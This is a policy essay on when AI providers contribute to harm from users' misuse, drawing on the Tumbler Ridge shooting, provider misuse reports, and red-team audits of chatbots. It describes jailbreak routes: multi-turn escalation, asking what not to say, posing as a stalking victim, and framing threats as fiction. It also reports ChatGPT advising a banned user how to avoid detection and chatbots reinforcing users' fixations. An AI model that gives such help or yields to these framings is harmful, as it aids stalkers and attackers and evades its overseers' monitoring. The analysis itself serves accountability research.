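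Some harms are foreseeable before anyone reports an AI system being used for them. Criminals were already phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble when voice cloning was still poor. A provider that adds a good voice cloner to its chatbot should expect criminals to try using it for this scam.

A general-purpose model can help with almost any abuse that involves words or pictures, and providers can foresee nearly all such abuse in general terms. If general foresight were enough, every provider should have known about almost every misuse, and the test would no longer distinguish careful providers from careless ones. But if the test required providers to foresee the particular user and victim, it would excuse nearly all of them.

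The best approach is to ask how specific the provider's knowledge was and expect an equally specific response. A provider may know that a kind of abuse exists, that a pattern of it has appeared on its own service, or that a particular account is involved. A van hire company, for example, knows that people sometimes use vans for burglary. This is a reason to check driving licences but not to turn customers away. If thieves use six vans from the same depot in a month, the company should review how that depot hires out its vans. If a customer asks how fast a van must go to kill a pedestrian, the clerk should refuse the hire and perhaps call the police.

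### Knowing about a kind of abuse

A provider that knows only that some people make threats cannot identify a particular suspect or victim, so its precautions, such as safety training and limits on bulk messages, have to apply to everyone. For the most serious kinds of abuse, it should have precautions in place before releasing the model. For minor abuse, such as writing fake restaurant reviews for a friend, a line in the usage policy may be enough.

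Large providers clearly know, in general terms, that some users will try to misuse their models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, intimidation, harassment, terrorism and weapons development among the uses the company may prohibit. OpenAI also refers to years of evaluations and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company would have little reason to forbid harassment or test for dangerous uses unless it expected some users to attempt them.

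OpenAI has nevertheless used "unforeseeable use" as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied this and attributed the harm to his misuse of the product, which it described in several alternative ways, including as "unforeseeable". Under the Guiding Principles, a provider making this argument would have to explain exactly what it could not foresee. It can foresee that some distressed teenagers will talk to a chatbot about suicide, even if it can't predict what any one of them will do.

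### Knowing about a pattern

Providers' own reports show that they also know about particular patterns of misuse. OpenAI published one such report in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a fake dating service for men in Indonesia, run with a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers sent their victims on staged "missions" that required larger and larger payments. They were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and claimed to take in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. OpenAI estimated that they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to HotNews.ro's *Raport OpenAI*.

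Another group in the report posed as law firms and American officials. They offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams, and charged a 15% fee in advance. Networks linked to Russia published AI-written articles in Argentina and sub-Saharan Africa, some under the name of an invented academic. HotNews.ro reports that OpenAI also banned the account of someone with ties to Chinese law enforcement, whose activity involved a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

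In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign run through Claude Code. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. The influence campaign seems to have reached few people.

These reports are good evidence of what the providers knew, but not of how much misuse there was. Providers choose which cases to publish, and can only describe the ones they caught. Organised scams and foreign propaganda also make more compelling reports than a man harassing his former girlfriend, so the absence of such harassment from a report does not mean it is rare.

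The Indonesian scammers used OpenAI's models to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and to write status reports that gave each victim a projected payout. Once a provider has seen reports like these, it knows what to look for in later scammers' prompts.

A provider that knows about a pattern of misuse should change its service as well as close accounts. If it bans ten groups that all used the same method but leaves the method available, the eleventh group is much more foreseeable than the first was. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits, for users of all ages, on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks. This is the right type of response, although it also makes ChatGPT less helpful to historians. A provider needs some time to confirm a pattern and design a response, so a second case a day after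 the first is little evidence that the provider was at fault.

The provider of an open-weight model can't observe patterns in the same way. It has to rely on outside reports and can apply what it learns only to later releases.

### Knowing about a particular account

A provider can learn about a dangerous account from its own monitoring or from a victim's report. A lawsuit filed in California in April 2026 involves both. A woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces her allegations.

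She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it. The next day a human reviewer decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking. In November she told OpenAI that he was her stalker and was using ChatGPT to write humiliating psychological reports about her. OpenAI called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but allegedly did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026.

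If what she says is accurate, the user's account warranted careful review in August, and OpenAI perhaps made an honest mistake then. Whether the stalking had been foreseeable no longer mattered by November, because she had told OpenAI that it was happening, named the victim and the user, and described the abuse.

A provider with such knowledge should have a competent person promptly review the account, stop any serious abuse and look for other accounts belonging to the same user. It should also consider whether someone in danger needs a warning, because closing an account does not by itself protect a person the user still intends to hurt.

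### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI saw

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

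Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI closed the account.

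It is still unclear how specific the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to ChatGPT were. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which draws on unnamed sources and parts of her chat history, reports that she had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall. She later told ChatGPT that she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but that the scenario had not been real.

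The two sides also dispute who made the decision. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The Korean lawyer 정 notes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026) that OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved.

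O'Leary said the company had not made a referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI was also worried about reporting too many people. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another account of the Journal's reporting, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and its investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company noted that an unannounced police visit could be very distressing for a young person and their family.

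Van Rootselaar soon began using a second account. Over the following months she discussed guns and explosives with ChatGPT, which also advised her how to avoid being flagged again, according to Mother Jones. She used it until the day of the attack. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered the second account only after her name became public. It has not explained why the system failed to detect the account.

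### What OpenAI changed

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current criteria. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

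Solomon wanted more from OpenAI, and in March he asked it to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already called for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

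OpenAI now makes many more referrals. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company counted over 200 in that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison. If the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year is right, OpenAI made more referrals in those three months than it used to make in six years. The count does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

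British Columbia's government sued in September, seeking compensation for what it called "not just foreseeable but known harm", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. By November OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting and asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. It argued that it had no duty to alert the police, and that psychotherapists' duty to protect third parties did not apply to it. It also pointed out that Van Rootselaar had sent about three messages a day from November 2025, down from about 30, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

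On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions. The logs should help show what OpenAI's reviewers could see.

### Should OpenAI have done more?

OpenAI knew about a particular account, so whether violence was foreseeable in general is no longer the issue. OpenAI gives too much weight to the fact that the user did not mention the school. Someone who describes shooting strangers at a mall and later shoots people at a school has done the kind of thing she described, in a different place. The company needed to judge whether she might really hurt people, and it could do that without knowing where.

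The decision not to call the police is hard to assess without the full logs. Many people write violent fiction, and a provider can't report all of them. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, so her messages falling below it doesn't show that the decision was reasonable. Requiring evidence of imminent planning before calling the police also seems too strict, since the police can make inquiries that a provider can't. If the investigators found a credible threat and their managers overruled them to protect the company's image, OpenAI's due diligence was inadequate. If they were only uneasy about some violent stories, the decision is easier to defend.

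The second account may be the stronger ground for criticism. Once OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT, her most predictable next step was to try to come back. OpenAI foresaw this, because it had a system to prevent it. Whether the system was good enough depends on facts that are not yet public. If she registered with the same telephone number, for example, failing to detect her would be hard to excuse, but a new address and device might have defeated a good system.

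A bad decision counts as contribution only if it made the harm more likely or worse. British Columbia claims that one call could have prevented the shooting, but nobody has established what the police would have done. The second account is more directly connected to the harm. Sources told Mother Jones that details of the attack suggest Van Rootselaar used some tactics she had discussed with ChatGPT. If they are right, and reasonable checks would have kept her off the service, OpenAI contributed to the harm regardless of what the police might have done. OpenAI denies the families' allegations.

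### The objection from hindsight

After a shooting, earlier violent messages can look like clear warnings even if they didn't at the time. OpenAI faces a similar suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has replied that it could not have known what that gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A case from the summer 2025 meeting shows why this objection deserves attention. A teenager in Texas had ChatGPT play out scenarios in which he shot his teachers and classmates, and he uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. According to Mint, OpenAI did not report him, and OpenAI employees knew of no violence he had committed at the time of the Journal's report. If he had attacked the school, almost everyone would now say that OpenAI should have known.

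This problem can be worse when very few flagged users are dangerous. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users go on to attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 would catch the five but also send the police after 9,995 people who were never going to hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, his response to Tumbler Ridge, the law professor Geist (2026) argued that AI companies should be more open instead of making more reports to the police.

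Judging the provider on the information it had at the time answers the hindsight objection. The Texas case was a serious warning whether or not an attack followed, and a decision to report the user could have been right even if he turned out to be harmless. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, without the benefit of hindsight. That doesn't prove they were right, but it shows that at least some of the people who looked could see the danger.

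OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weaker evidence, because it came after the shooting. But O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which would be before the attack. Should OpenAI have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed? Rechecking every old case might have been impractical, but rechecking those that staff had wanted to report would not have taken long.

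An independent panel could test for hindsight by reviewing the June 2025 file together with other violent accounts from the same month, without knowing what any of the users did later. If most of the panel chose Van Rootselaar's account for referral, OpenAI could not dismiss the criticism as hindsight. If they chose twenty others and passed over hers, the company would have a good defence.

Hindsight is less of a problem for the other two levels of knowledge, because one user's later actions do not affect whether a provider tested its model for threats before release or changed its service after a series of scams.

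### The objection that it rewards companies for not looking

OpenAI was answerable for its decision in June 2025 partly because its system had found the account. If it had never monitored ChatGPT for violence, reviewers would not have disagreed and there would have been no decision to criticise. 정 calls it a paradox that a company that monitors for misuse may bear more responsibility than one that doesn't.

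The "should have known" standard is meant to keep providers from reducing their responsibility by avoiding knowledge. Suppose one provider monitors for threats but mishandles the account of the man who sent them to the journalist, while a competitor doesn't monitor at all. The first provider failed with one account. The competitor knew that people write threats and chose not to look for them, so it failed everyone whom reasonable monitoring would have protected. It should have known what that monitoring would have found, so its ignorance doesn't put it in a less serious category of responsibility.

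Published misuse reports also make it harder for a provider to argue that it could not have foreseen a misuse. Once OpenAI has described how a gang used its models to run a dating scam, other providers have a report of a similar system being misused, which the OECD gives as an example of what makes misuse foreseeable.

The objection still has some force in practice, because a provider that doesn't monitor use leaves less evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the provincial government and the school district referred to more than 4,000 pages of messages, according to Infobae. Someone harmed through a service that monitors nothing and deletes its logs every night might have only the threats themselves as evidence. A National Contact Point could reduce the advantage of not monitoring by asking the provider to explain what reasonable monitoring would have found, and by counting an unexplained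 lack of monitoring against it. The provider might have a good explanation, since monitoring reduces users' privacy.

A complaints channel is much less intrusive than reading everyone's messages. If the journalist could send the provider three of the threats, the provider could search any records it kept for the same sentences and perhaps find the account that afternoon. It would then have the same specific knowledge as a provider that had read every message.

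## When do design choices make a provider a contributor?

The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI includes two scenarios about the same product. The fictional Company X sells a surveillance system that tracks workers through cameras, e-mails and the programs on their laptops, and flags behaviour such as frequent complaints about the company. In one scenario, Company A, which has reportedly paid a fine for unlawful union-busting, buys the system for a warehouse and uses it to help decide which suspected union organisers to dismiss. The OECD concludes that Company X is contributing to the harm. In the other scenario, a university gets the system for a productivity study and also uses it to monitor its own staff, and the OECD concludes that Company X is not contributing.

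The OECD gives three reasons for its conclusion about the warehouse. The system's intended use was likely to cause harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. The OECD judges the university's case only by the stated use and the customer, without mentioning safeguards, although they must have been just as weak because the system was the same.

The university scenario is not a very good example of unforeseeable misuse, because it isn't hard to imagine a large employer like a university using a worker-monitoring system on its own staff. The OECD also uses "intended use" to mean the use Company X designed the system for in the warehouse scenario, but the use the customer reported in the university scenario. A customer can report a harmless use while planning a harmful one, as a stalker does when he tells a chatbot that he is writing a novel.

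### Which tests work for a chatbot?

Two of the three tests do not work for a general-purpose model with unknown users. The model's intended use covers almost anything people do with words or pictures, most of which is harmless, and an anonymous user has no record to check. If the university scenario were applied literally, almost no chatbot provider would therefore count as a contributor, however careless it was.

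The OECD can't mean this, because it also says that contribution or linkage often stems from "unmitigated risks in product design or high-risk end users". The word "or" suggests that poor design can be enough even when the customer isn't suspicious. The test of safeguards can be applied without knowing who the customer is, so it matters most for a chatbot.

The other two tests are still useful if modified. A provider can look at what people actually do with the product rather than its intended use. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics set up image editors on Hugging Face that recorded requests but produced no pictures. They received more than 1,000 requests in a week, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone.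 That is about three in five of all requests. These editors may have attracted people whom better-protected services had turned away, so the figure can't be generalised to all image editors. But a company that saw such figures for its own editor could hardly claim that harmful use was unusual.

A provider can also judge risk by an account's record instead of a customer's. If it has already warned an account twice about threats, the user is high-risk, even if the provider doesn't know their name.

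### The decisions a provider controls

In its paper on business models, UN Human Rights expects technology companies to stress-test and improve their designs to reduce severe harm, and not to optimise only for revenue or convenience. It also notes that a design can promote abusive content without anyone intending it. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) go further in *Invisible No More*, a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls. They argue that many of these harms come from design and governance decisions that enable, encourage and normalise abuse.

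A provider's design decision can enable misuse by giving users something they need for it, encourage misuse by making users want to do it or want it more, or merely fail to prevent it. Encouragement is the clearest form of contribution. In the other two cases, whether the provider is a contributor or only directly linked depends mostly on what it should have known about the risk and what it did about it.

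A text model learns to write threats from much the same text that teaches it to write thrillers, so a provider's choice of training text is usually only a failure to prevent misuse. But an image model that has seen no nude bodies will draw them badly, so including nude images in its training data helps enable fake nudes. This matters especially for open-weight models, because users can remove a filter more easily than they can teach the model something new. McGlynn and colleagues think that training on users' own conversations probably reinforces misogynistic and violent patterns. A company that kept misogynistic or violent conversations in its training data because they held users' attention would come close to encouraging abuse.

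New capabilities enable new kinds of misuse. Investigators asked the chatbot Grok for a plan to stalk a classmate, whom they described as an athlete at a named university. Grok combined game schedules and social media profiles into a detailed plan. A model without access to current information about people could have given only general advice. In an American case, a stalker used two custom chatbot services to impersonate a former friend and invite strangers to her home for sex. A provider that releases search or custom chatbots without any check on their use against named people has enabled a foreseeable abuse. Providers don't necessarily have to withhold these features, which have many good uses. The OECD suggests releasing systems gradually as evidence about their risks emerges.

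Gaps in what a model refuses generally leave it open to misuse. A chatbot refused when UNESCO asked it for help harassing a woman online, but it supplied detailed insults when asked what not to say. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, found that a user could learn stalking methods by claiming to be a stalking victim and asking for a safety plan. This gap is hard to close because real victims ask the same question.

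The provider also decides which requests count as abusive. In October 2026 the Guardian asked several chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, although both refused to remove a woman's dress, according to Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds*. Gemini refused at first, but produced a picture without the hijab when asked to make the woman look more "Western". Here the rule itself seems to have been too narrow, which is easier to attribute to the provider than a mistake in enforcing the rule, such as a filter missing a badly worded request.

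Default settings can encourage abuse. McGlynn and colleagues report that the character platform Chub AI suggests "violent rape" and "domestic abuse" as standard categories for role-play, which presents them to users who hadn't thought of either. A subtler default is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which can develop when training rewards answers that people like. The magazine Futurism identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. The person who threatened the journalist already wanted to frighten her, but a chatbot that kept agreeing that she deserved it could have strengthened that wish. Chatbots also offer help that users haven't requested. When Refuge asked about sending harmful posts anonymously, some suggested further ways to avoid being traced.

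Marketing encourages misuse when it presents abuse as a reason to use the product. An advertisement that shows someone using a chatbot to humiliate a former girlfriend clearly does this. An advertisement that only calls the chatbot "uncensored" is ambiguous, because it may appeal to novelists as well as to stalkers.

Setting no limit on volume is normally a failure to prevent misuse, but it matters a great deal when the quantity is part of the harm. Several hundred threats frightened the journalist in a way that three might not have. If the provider had instead built a tool for sending thousands of personalised messages to strangers, and offered it to new accounts without checks, it would have enabled the campaign.

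Weak monitoring also fails to prevent misuse. According to McGlynn and colleagues, some companies prohibit harassment but don't actively look for violations. The OECD suggests collecting information about customers and restricting risky capabilities, with closer checks where the risk is higher. UN Human Rights accepts that a service built on privacy may have legitimate difficulty finding abusers. A provider that promises not to read messages therefore has more reason to get its refusals and limits right.

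### The same requests, different chatbots

In 2025 and 2026 several groups put the same abusive requests to competing chatbots. The most detailed of these tests, McGill University's *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on ten harmful objectives in English and French. The objectives included inciting violence, bullying children and finding tools for making fake nudes. An AI model played the attacker, starting each conversation innocently and escalating over as many as 20 turns. Another model judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the chatbot gave a convincing and specific answer without refusing.

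Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded. Each system faced 60 attacks, with these success rates:

| Product | Through the API | In the public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No API available | 5% |

Steel and colleagues concluded that the gap was a "fixable design choice, not a technical limit". Meta AI's app relied on a filter that blocked conversations before the model could answer, while Claude relied mainly on the model itself to refuse.

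An earlier test produced a quite different ranking. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten would help. The chatbots gave the American accounts helpful responses 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time, according to Gizmodo. Perplexity assisted in every case and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude had the highest refusal rate, at 68%, but still assisted in 31% of cases, according to the data site Voronoi.

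Tests of image editing also found large differences. In January 2026 nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok produced them in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every time when given the same or nearly identical requests, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. For its Hugging Face report, AI Forensics asked nine popular image-editing models to make the woman in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven complied after a single plain request.

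The privacy group EPIC published a smaller test in which Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first, to provide "someone's home address". The question named nobody, so the refusals are weak evidence of what the chatbots would do with a real name. Grok had apparently given out addresses in an earlier case.

### Does a rival's better result prove that a safer design was available?

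A rival's better result shows that a model can refuse those requests, but not that the provider could have achieved the same at a reasonable cost.

The products must first be comparable. Claude refused to remove the hijab, but it had no image-editing feature, so its refusal doesn't show how to build a safe image editor. The safer product must also remain useful, since a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score in most of these tests. Steel and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbots refused harmless requests, but they found that Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of runs and was reacting to the harmless openings, not the later escalation. Its 5% result may therefore be due as much to indiscriminate blocking as to good design.

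Meta AI's results also show how much depends on the test. It assisted in 97% of cases in one test and gave way in 5% of attacks in the other, about six months later. The requests and scoring were different, and Meta may have changed the product in between. A chatbot can do well on one measure and badly on another, so neither figure is a general grade for safety. For *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) had five models write headlines for articles about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. Claude left the claim uncorrected least often, in 13.8% of headlines, compared with 24.8% for Meta's model. But when it did, it was the most likely to mention the immigrants' ethnicity.

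Chance also affected the results. Steel and colleagues generally ran each attack three times, and in 27% of cases it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The difference between 5% and 7% in their results is therefore not meaningful, but 2% and 62% are much too far apart for chance to explain.

The Reuters test is the best evidence that a safer design was available. ChatGPT and Gemini edit pictures of people, as the hijab test showed, but they refused every request to sexualise the reporters. Their developers had evidently found a way to offer image editing without this abuse, so a competitor would need a good explanation for not doing the same.

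A provider's own earlier model can be an even better comparison than a rival's, because the provider can't say it lacked the methods. Google released a new version of Gemini's Flash model during the McGill audit. One of six attacks seeking help with bullying children succeeded against the old version, and all six succeeded against the new one. Successful attacks involving requests about self-harm fell from ten out of 12 to four. Six attacks are too few to prove that Google made its model worse, but a result like this before release should prompt more testing.

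Even a clear comparison shows only that the provider could have done better. The provider contributed only if it also had reason to act before the harm and the missing safeguard made the harm more likely or worse. A provider is not excused because its rivals are equally bad. When the McGill attacker asked the public apps for help finding tools to make fake nudes, ChatGPT gave in on all six runs, Claude on four and Meta AI on two. None of them sets a good standard for the others, but all three companies could have expected the request.

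### Help that exists elsewhere

A provider may reply that a user it refuses will go elsewhere, and this is often true. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied how accessible deepfake models are, using data on thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people, under pressure from payment processors, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

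A provider that contributes to harm isn't excused because others contributed too, and the same is true of the businesses that polluted a town's water. The OECD expects each company to do its part and not shift its responsibility to others.

The argument also assumes that the alternatives are equally good. McGlynn and colleagues acknowledge that search engines provide similar information about the grooming of children, but point out that a chatbot supplies it quickly and adapts it to follow-up questions. Someone who has to find, download and learn to run a model may give up or reconsider. A determined person probably won't, but plenty of abuse is impulsive. A teenager who is angry with a classmate may no longer want a fake nude of her a few days later.

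Still, the alternatives available to a user affect the size of the provider's contribution, which has to be substantial under the OECD Guidelines. If a user asks a chatbot for the address of a politician's public office and then sends a threat there, the chatbot has saved the user a few seconds, which is trivial. The threats to the journalist are different because no search engine could have supplied them. The contribution should be measured against what the user would probably have done without the model, which may be much less than what was theoretically possible.

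### Is a chatbot a neutral tool?

Another defence is that a tool does not contribute to harm, because its user alone decides what to do with it. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face executives came close to this view in a magazine article on deepfake pornography, writing that "responsibility lies with society as a whole".

The defence is partly persuasive. A provider doesn't contribute to a threat merely because its model writes good English, just as a company that makes kitchen knives doesn't contribute to every stabbing. OHCHR takes the same view of ordinary loans.

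But unlike a knife maker, the provider of a hosted chatbot is involved each time its product is used. It processes every request, and it has usually trained the model to refuse some of them. ChatGPT would remove a hijab but not a dress because of how OpenAI had trained and restricted it, whether or not anyone there had thought about hijabs. A provider that sets such limits can't claim to have no influence over what its product is used for. A provider that trains its model to refuse nothing isn't neutral either, because it has the same control and has chosen not to use it.

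The defence is stronger for open-weight models, whose providers don't see the requests, but these providers still decide what to train the model on, what to test and whether to release it. According to IBTimes UK, the lead researcher at AI Forensics said that developers on Hugging Face could choose whether to add safeguards, and that many had not. The OECD warns that people can use AI systems for harm even when the systems were designed to be innocuous. A provider's defence therefore needs more than a harmless purpose.

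### Misuse that gets past good safeguards

No safeguard stops every attack, and even the most resistant system in the McGill audit failed once in 60 attempts. The OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not perfection, so one successful attack doesn't show that a provider contributed. Because results vary so much between attempts, one refusal doesn't show that a design is safe either.

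A low failure rate can offer limited protection if users can keep trying. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The provider could reduce that chance by making the model refuse more reliably, or by detecting and closing accounts with repeated refusals. Closing the account after ten attempts would lower the chance of success to about 18% without any change to the model. The improvement would be smaller if the user came back with a new account.

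A provider should therefore combine safeguards that fail in different ways. The OECD lists content filters, fixed safe answers and limits on the number of outputs among the possible tools, and says their relevance depends on the system. It also expects companies to update a system as they learn from its use.

A provider with such safeguards would still have a good defence if the sender had got past them by presenting each threat as dialogue for a novel. The defence would be much weaker if red-teamers had reported the trick in January and the provider still had not fixed it when the threats began in June.

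## How have the categories been applied to Facebook in Myanmar and to Grok?

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, torture and rape against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Many people had been using Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, and human rights organisations have applied the UN categories to Facebook's part in the violence. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. The courts and regulators that took up that case seem to have judged it only under their own laws.

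### Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya

Government and military accounts on Facebook spread anti-Rohingya propaganda, as did the ultranationalist Buddhist monk Ashin Wirathu, according to Quartz's *In Myanmar, Facebook has now turned into a beast, UN investigators say*. The material included racist cartoons, falsified images and staged news reports. Because state bodies used the service to spread propaganda, Facebook was at least directly linked to the harm that followed, even if its private users did not count as business relationships.

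Users wrote the posts, but Facebook's ranking system influenced who saw them. The company built algorithms that selected some posts for promotion, when it could have simply stored posts and shown them in date order. Critics have concentrated on this design choice.

#### The UN fact-finding mission

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chairman of a UN fact-finding mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. He said it had "substantively contributed" to acrimony and conflict among the public, and that social media there meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). Darusman was describing Facebook's effect on society, although his statement sounds like a finding of contribution under the Guiding Principles. He did not discuss what the company had known or how well it had responded.

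The mission used milder language in its report that August. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where for most users Facebook was the internet. According to Euronews (2018), it described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", although it said the response had improved in recent months. By contrast, it concluded that Myanmar's civilian government had "contributed to the commission of atrocity crimes".

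The mission also wanted an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. In its detailed findings, partly reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, it recommended the UN's business and human rights principles as a baseline for social media platforms. It did not place Facebook in any of the three categories.

#### BSR's assessment for Facebook

Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, the consultancy that later wrote the guides to generative AI. BSR kept editorial control of the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) and used a method based on the Guiding Principles. Its staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted more than 60 people, including some whose rights were at risk.

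BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence offline. Facebook's Alex Warofka accepted this in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), writing "We agree that we can and should do more" and adding that the company had invested heavily in the problem that year. But the security forces had begun their campaign in August 2017, before that investment.

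According to Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), the assessment considered whether Facebook had caused or contributed to harm to people's security, privacy and other rights, and concluded that it had not. The assessment did not consider whether Facebook was directly linked to the harm.

That omission is serious because a reader could take the denial to mean that Facebook had no involvement, when direct linkage was the obvious alternative. The denial is also hard to reconcile with BSR's main conclusion, because Ruggie's factors point towards contribution when a company should have known that people were using its service to incite violence and did too little about it.

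#### Amnesty International's conclusion

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) applied the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidance to Meta, formerly Facebook. Amnesty considered Meta's role in the harm, its knowledge of the risks and its efforts to reduce them. It distinguished between knowledge of the general risk that Meta's algorithms could do harm and knowledge of the particular risks in Myanmar.

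Amnesty International concluded that Meta's algorithms had "proactively amplified" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, which substantially increased the risk of mass violence. It found that Meta knew or should have known what was happening. Adequate due diligence could have identified many of the risks, and effective measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. Amnesty therefore judged that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm, which also meets the OECD's requirement that a contribution be substantial.

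Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and its conclusion is not legally binding. Its criticism of Meta's response is well supported, since the company itself had agreed that it did too little. It is harder to establish how much the ranking of posts affected the violence, because nobody can show what would have happened in 2017 if Facebook had listed posts by date. Ethnic tension and discrimination had been building for decades, and the army could have burned villages without a social network.

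For contribution, however, it is enough that Meta's conduct made the abuse more likely or worse. Promoting calls for violence against a minority that many people already hated is a stronger case of contribution than the Debevoise draft's oil project in a tense region. Amnesty's classification is therefore reasonable, even though the size of Meta's contribution is uncertain.

#### Meta's response

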